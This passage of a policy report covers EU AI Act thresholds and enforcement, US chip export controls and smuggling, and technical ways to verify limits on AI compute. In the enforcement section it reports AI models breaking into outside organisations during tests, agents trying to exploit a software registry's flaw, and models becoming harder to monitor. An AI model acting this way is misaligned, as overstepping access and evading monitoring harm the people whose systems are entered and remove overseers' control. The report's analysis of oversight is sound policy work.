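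- training the new model: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The Act counts compute used to generate training data, but the total is still about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold. The new model would not match the old one at everything, but it might copy a particular dangerous skill quite well.

The threshold also covers models that pose little danger. The 400-billion-parameter model was near the frontier in 2024 and is well behind it now, yet the law still presumes that it poses systemic risk. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will exceed the threshold. Raising it would exempt them, but would also exempt more efficient and distilled models.

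Regulators have considered several alternatives to compute thresholds. The Act lets the Commission take account of benchmark results and market reach, and it presumes that a model has high reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. California adds a test of the developer's revenue. The American executive order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but they require access to a model that already exists, and current tests are unreliable. Counting users misses a dangerous model that only its developer runs. Compute is more useful for choosing which models to examine first than for deciding which are dangerous, but this works only if the Commission is willing to designate smaller models too and has staff who can identify them.

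### The Commission's powers and their first use

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalise developers that ignored their duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, or withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

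The procedure gives companies more protection than Anthropic had under the American export order in June. Before fining a developer, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. These protections also make the European process slower.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received them. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

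The AI Office then turned to the summer's break-ins by AI models. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, and OpenAI's models had done much the same. According to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November the Commission further asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

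In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its new powers, the Commission had not publicly fined a frontier developer or restricted a model.

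The duty to report incidents has had mixed results. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but it did not report a May incident in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers disclosed the incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the company also did not report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

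OpenAI may have broken no rule in either case, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Its definition of a "serious incident" depends mainly on harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An escape in which the agent does little damage and then stops might not qualify, although regulators would want to know about it before a worse one happens. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the law required a report on the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for future incidents.

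### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since the break-ins happened during tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" and says experts have not settled how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

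The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's wording partly supports this, since developers must address systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the drafters were thinking of planned trials, and it is not obvious that a test counts as a real-world trial because the model escapes.

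An exemption for work before sale is harder to invoke if the model was already on sale in Europe, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. The Commission could also treat the break-in as evidence that OpenAI had assessed the risks of its commercial models badly. The Commission's position is weakest when a company uses a model only for its own research and never intends to sell it in Europe. The same gap limits the American rules on internal use.

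Even a clear win on this point might achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told Soares that a company could shut down the model and say it now uses a different one. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead require restrictions on models' internet access until the company fixes its safety problems. That would be more useful than recalling a model that isn't sold in Europe.

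### Influence over models built elsewhere

Mistral is European, but the companies at the frontier are American, so the EU's main leverage is access to its market of about 450 million people. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier openly threatened to limit that access, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

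Developers can reduce that leverage by releasing models late in Europe or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing versions of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Several of the most capable models of 2026 went first to small groups of partners, and the EU has little power to threaten removal of a model that few Europeans have. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, European users lost access within hours without any decision by the EU.

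Trade is a further constraint. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December, the US Trade Representative named European firms, including Mistral, that could face retaliation. These threats mainly concerned the EU's laws on online platforms and its fines under them. A fine of several hundred million euros for OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring the AI Act into the same dispute.

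The Commission also has few technical staff compared with the companies. Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluating models. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, which has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but neither can replace engineers who test models every day. Supporters of an open letter that Uuk describes, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warn that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results.

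Standards have also been slow to arrive. Under the Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply. The code was meant to serve until such standards exist, but delays to the standards for high-risk systems suggest that it may have to serve for years, while frontier models change every few months.

Still, the rules have arguably changed what companies do. A developer can keep a feature out of Europe, but it cannot easily evaluate a model or secure its weights for European customers alone, so the work it does to comply benefits customers everywhere. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI set out how its safety and security work matched the code shortly before enforcement began. xAI, which had missed its own deadline for a voluntary safety framework, signed the code's safety chapter but rejected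 the rest.

Much of this would have happened anyway. Several companies had safety frameworks before the code existed, and a company's own account of its compliance is weak evidence that its conduct changed. The report on Hugging Face is better evidence, because it went to a foreign regulator under a legal duty that has no federal equivalent in the United States. In September, OpenAI also announced a faster internal system for reporting misbehaving models, but by then it was under pressure from its staff and the press as well as from Brussels. So far the Act seems to have affected what developers document and disclose much more than what they build or how fast they build it.

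## Controls on the export of AI chips

Nobody can build a frontier model without chips, so export controls can constrain even a developer that doesn't need European customers. Since 2022 the United States has used its position in the chip industry to limit how much compute Chinese developers can get.

Chips are suited to export controls because they are physical. Customs officers can count them and stop them at a port, which they can't do with an algorithm. Frontier training also takes so many chips that they are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems of more than 100,000 AI chips that cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A few companies also do most of the work at each step of chip production.

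| Step | Leading companies | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands); Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, SMEE |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (US) | Huawei |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | CXMT |
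| Packaging processor and memory together | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | JCET |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Inspur |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | Alibaba, Tencent |

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.

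Most of the factories that make advanced chips are outside the United States. The US government claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses both.

### How the rules changed

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with each other, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection speed criterion and extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

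The bureau's main measure of a chip is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by eight bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. Including the number of bits stops a designer from getting around the limit by quoting speed at a different precision.

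In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing worldwide, with easy access for close allies, caps for most other countries and a continued ban for China. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

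The Trump administration first tightened and then loosened controls on China itself. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, and three months later it let them resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

### What China can buy or rent in late 2026

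The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned Trump's promise into a rule in January. The bureau issued a second rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in November.

| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Shipping H200s, AMD's MI325X or weaker controlled chips from the US to China | Licence, decided case by case |
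| Shipping stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, to China | Licence, normally refused |
| Selling controlled chips to a Chinese company's operations in a third country | Licence, normally refused |
| Renting a Chinese company large amounts of compute in a foreign data centre | Licence, decided case by case |
| Shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the US and the seller files reports |

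To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to American customers. An American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and military users remain excluded.

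The rental rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s. At 40% of their peak eight-bit speed, 760 H200s would take a little over six months to perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. They would reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about 19 days. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under the limit at each of several unlinked sites. It would be difficult to spread one training run across them, but not to run a finished model or generate training data. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts, and it gives existing providers 90 days to get a licence.

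Legal sales have been much smaller than the rules allow. Companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. Beijing now limits imports too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Chinese companies had to keep most of the chips the United States allowed them to buy outside the mainland.

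AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping. It also reports that by November several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. At about $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for about 80,000 chips, so if the Hong Kong figure is right, Nvidia probably had not yet recorded most of that stock as sales.

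### Smuggled and rented chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had been getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He and the company had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control where its chips go after a sale.

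Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China. One of its former executives was a woman with whom Huang had an undisclosed relationship. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how the company grew. In October 2023 the United States barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Three weeks later a new Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which sellers could ship without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

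Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suspects that one of these suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. The export rules do not stop anyone from selling AI chips to a Chinese company inside the United States. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. If the account is right, much of what Megaspeed did required only a sale to a company whose real customers were Chinese, without any false customs papers.

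Huang gave the senators no figure for the number of diverted chips, and outside estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 with its share of the server draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, while 140,000 would draw only about 0.2 gigawatts. Both estimates can be right only if smuggling grew several times over or most of the chips arrived by means other than smuggling.

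### How large is the gap in compute?

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and company documents to estimate that the site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028.

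Horinger runs on Huawei's own chips, so the comparison is a fair test of what China can build without foreign chips. It is a much weaker guide to the total compute that Chinese developers can use. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is right, smuggled and diverted chips provide nearly as much compute as Colossus 2, although they are scattered among many owners and nobody could use them all for one training run.

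Huawei's output is also limited: *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates it at roughly 4% of Nvidia's in total compute. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia will get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte.

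SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips for training had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still answered most users' requests on Western hardware. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. China can evidently do serious AI work on its own chips, but more slowly and at greater cost.

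### Does the lead leave room for caution?

Some people support chip controls because they worry about AI safety. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI depends on large amounts of advanced compute.
2. The controls greatly reduce the compute that Chinese developers have.
3. With less compute, those developers stay further behind.
4. American developers, or their government, will use some of the lead to be careful.

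Frontier AI depends on compute. The amount used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Export controls have held back China's own chip production, but their effect on Chinese developers' total compute is much harder to judge because of smuggling and rental.

It is less clear how far this keeps Chinese models behind. If the frontier's training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a developer with a fourteenth as much compute should be almost two years behind (ln 14 / ln 4.1 ≈ 1.9). The actual lag is some months, and even the pessimistic forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) is only nine months. Foreign chips, distillation and efficient algorithms presumably account for most of the difference. The compute gap could matter more in future, because a company that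 automates its research needs chips to run the AI researchers as well as to train models.

The premise about caution has the least support. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The heads of four American developers called for slower progress in September 2026 but have set no limit. Politicians who favour controls mostly talk about winning. "Losing this race is not an option," the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said at Huang's hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted both tighter controls and limits on AI development at home, so the two aims are compatible, but no export rule connects them.

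The lead would let the United States pause briefly without being overtaken, but it helps less with a longer halt. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. If controls extended that to nine months, the United States could pause alone for three more months. That might be enough to fix a particular flaw, but probably not to learn how to control superintelligence.

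### Do the controls make the race worse?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete mainly with each other, so a weaker China changes that competition very little, although critics argue that a country with a secure lead will race harder. The companies would have a better excuse to rush if Chinese models were level with theirs. The controls have not made American developers careful, but there is little sign that they have made them reckless.

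The objection that controls push China towards its own chips is stronger. Chinese developers prefer Western hardware when they can get it, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. When the controls block access to Western hardware, companies like DeepSeek have to help Huawei improve. The American controls become less useful as more Chinese factories become able to supply frontier developers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

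However, Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022, and it went on restricting imports after Washington agreed to sell H200s, so selling more chips would not necessarily make China dependent again. The effect of the controls also depends on which step of the supply chain they cover. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can make for them.

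The American and Chinese governments continued to discuss AI in 2026 with the controls in place, so the controls have not ruled out cooperation, but they may affect what China would accept. An agreement to freeze compute at present levels would preserve the American advantage, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that this was its purpose. But relaxing the controls is one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange for limits on both sides. An agreement would also be easier to check while China's best chips still come from a few foreign factories whose output inspectors can count.

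### What chip controls cannot do

An American company can fill a data centre with a million chips and use them to automate its own AI research without breaking any export rule. The rules do not require it to test its models or to be able to contain them. American companies can even avoid the new licence requirement in Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries. The US government could attach safety conditions to sales abroad, and the Diffusion Rule would have given better access to buyers that accepted certain safeguards, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. But conditions on foreign buyers would not apply to the developers that are furthest ahead.

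Export rules also cannot recall published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints. Chips are one of these, because whoever downloads the weights needs hardware to run them. But running one copy takes very little hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a single server with eight H200s, which has more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory. Chip controls can limit how many copies a Chinese company runs, and perhaps delay the next open-weight model, but they cannot keep a small group from using one that already exists.

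The Diffusion Rule controlled exports of closed model weights but exempted published weights, and the November rule removed that control. The government still has its general export powers, which it used against Anthropic's closed models in June.

### Pressure to loosen the controls

Nvidia has the most to gain from selling to China, and Huang lobbied for months before the administration eased the H200 policy. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The argument is that if China's developers build on American chips and software, American companies keep the revenue and influence that would otherwise go to Huawei. Beijing's unwillingness to let them buy the chips weakens this argument. Sales would also strengthen China's AI capabilities. The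 Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and companies applied to export more than that.

The government also earns money from the sales, because the chips incur a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. On $2.4 billion of chips, the tariff would be about $600 million. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. But the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule.

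China also has bargaining power, because American industry depends on its rare earths and other materials. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume chip sales to China in 2025 to restart those shipments. Later that year, during a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that had extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies.

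Congress may make such trades harder. McGuire expects it to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026, which would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months. He also expects it to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type than its extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML is Dutch and would lose sales, so the ban would be much easier to enforce with the Dutch government's help.

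## Technical means of checking limits on AI development

Unlike an export rule, which takes effect when someone sells or ships a chip, a limit on AI development would have to hold for as long as the chip works, so inspectors would have to keep checking. They would need to establish where the chips are, what they are doing, and whether anyone is carrying out forbidden research. Engineers already know roughly how to locate chips. Telling what the chips are doing is harder, and no known method would reliably uncover forbidden research.

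*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the chips a country has declared from those it may have hidden. Inspectors have to find any hidden chips and check that the owners of declared chips are telling the truth about how they use them. The paper proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheater would have to get past several at once. One layer relies on security features inside the chips. Two rely on devices that outsiders attach, namely sensors that measure things like power use and taps on the data passing between chips. A government that doesn't trust a chip's maker could still trust its own power sensor. The other three layers rely on people, including whistleblowers.

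### Locating chips with timed signals

GPS is a poor way to track AI chips. Its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so:

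maximum cable distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within about 1,000 km of cable from the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, a chip that replies that quickly is not in China. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler who built a private radio relay could in principle reply in 10 milliseconds from 1,500 km away, but Hainan is farther than that.

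A quick reply proves that the chip is near, because its owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip might be in China or next door on a congested network. The test also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, which adds only 1.5 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can be longer than that.

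All of this assumes that the key stays inside the chip. If someone extracted it, a cheap device in Singapore could answer for the chip while the chip was moved elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as the main security problem.

A verified location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would have caught little of what Megaspeed allegedly did if its chips stayed in Southeast Asia and its Chinese customers used them remotely.

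CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, still judges timed signals to be the best available method when physical inspections back them up. The signals would give inspectors leads to follow. CSET thinks the cost would be feasible "but non-trivial", and that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), was more optimistic. It estimated that a few dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, but that figure probably leaves out most of the work of following up leads.

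The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of tracking advanced chips, through inspections, company attestations or timed signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

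Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location partly from signal delays. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it now covers more than 100,000 chips, while the Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 chips for China alone in the six months to May. Nvidia also has an interest in not finding problems among its own customers, so CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers.

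### Working out what the chips are doing

Inspectors would need a complete list of chips before they could check how owners use them. A registry would give every advanced chip a number at the factory and record its owner and location until the chip was destroyed. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, so counting new chips at the source is practical. Owners would have to declare the chips they had before the registry began.

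The count would have to be quite accurate. Suppose a site has registered 100,000 H100s and an inspector finds 98,000. At 40% of their peak eight-bit speed, the missing 2,000 would take about a week to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that no hardware leaves a site, but they cannot tell what the chips are computing by looking at them. Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors at declared sites continuously, and compare this to American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a federal inspector present.

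Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips a data center is running. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the server, 100,000 H100s draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company or an infrared satellite. A power reading also sets an upper bound on how much computation the chips can have done. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published figures on how often it would raise a false alarm.

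Software that analyses network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated. But if 10 of 1,000 jobs were forbidden and the software was right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them permitted. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

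An inspector could also ask a developer to prove what it trained. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each one from the earlier copy, and checks that the result matches the later copy. Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and the developer has faked 50. An inspector who reruns 60 has less than a 5% chance of missing every fake (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), after repeating 6% of the work.

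Identical training runs can produce slightly different results because of rounding, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheater might exploit. Ansari notes that the existing protocols are not provably secure and that none can handle a frontier run at a tolerable cost.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the declared run took place. To rule out a second, secret run on the same chips, Baker and colleagues would add up all the declared work and compare it with the total estimated from power meters and other sensors. If the estimate were 100 units of work and the site's owner could account for only 80, the owner would have to explain the other 20.

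### Limits built into the chips

Inspectors would need fewer visits if chips could measure and limit their own use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware may be able to falsify their readings. Ansari describes two more secure designs. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop an essential part of it. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The other design seals the chip in a tamper-resistant box with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Opening the box erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip.

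*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines several such limits into a "Compute Pause Button". The proposal would add chip registries, identity checks on people who use large amounts of compute, export controls and caps on production.

Offline licensing is the mechanism closest to a pause button. Each chip gets a budget of operations and stops or slows down when it has used them up, until its owner obtains a new licence. A licence for 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 15 days at 40% of peak speed. To impose a pause, the licensing authority would stop renewing licences. It could deliver licences on physical media, so the scheme would also work for chips with no internet connection. Intel has used a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock later.

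| Mechanism | What it does | Estimated time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation caps | Stop a training run at a set total | Several years | Owners can split a run into smaller ones |
| Offline licensing in firmware | Stops or slows a chip when its licence runs out | Under a year | Owners can tamper with it or forge licences |
| Fixed sets | Limit how many chips can exchange data quickly | Under a year | Training spread across sites needs less data exchange |
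| Model locking | Encrypts trained weights until an authority approves their release | One to five years | The developer can still use the model internally |

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that owners might split a run to stay under the caps. To catch this, they suggest coordinated checks across sites, limits on cluster size or central licence servers. They also describe a design by Petrie and colleagues (2024) for counting the operations used to train a model across many chips. Each secure processor would attach a receipt to its results showing how much computation they took, and pass the receipt to the next processor. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model.

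Fixed sets look less promising. Researchers at Google DeepMind have spread training across sites using a hundredth of the data exchange previously required, with comparable results. Ansari says startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are well below the frontier, but distributed training weakens any rule that assumes all the chips have to be in one place.

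Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that credible mechanisms for a pause already exist, but they also estimate that the mechanisms engineers could deliver within a year are the easiest for a determined owner to get around.

### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a basic version is ready long before a secure one.

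| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Physical inspection, rough power monitoring, cloud billing records, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Timed location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proofs of training, off-switches, licensing enforced by hardware |
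| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only if several governments sign, limits on networking built into chips |

The mechanisms a treaty between rivals would most need are mostly in the third row. A domestic regulator can often manage with billing records and legal powers, but a foreign government cannot rely on its rival's records. Ansari based the ratings on a reading of published work rather than tests or a survey of engineers, and chip companies may have made more progress than they have published. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says working prototypes of location checks already run on H100s.

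New chips also take time to displace old ones. Ansari cites estimates that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be making many more of its own chips, in which case the United States and its allies would have less power to decide what goes into them.

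Rapid growth in AI compute would shorten the wait for metered chips to make up most of the world's stock. If the stock doubled every year, today's chips would make up only a sixteenth of it after four years, even if nobody scrapped any. But that sixteenth would still be enough for many forbidden training runs. And a pause that stopped the production of new chips would leave the old, unmetered ones as the whole stock.

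### Finding forbidden research

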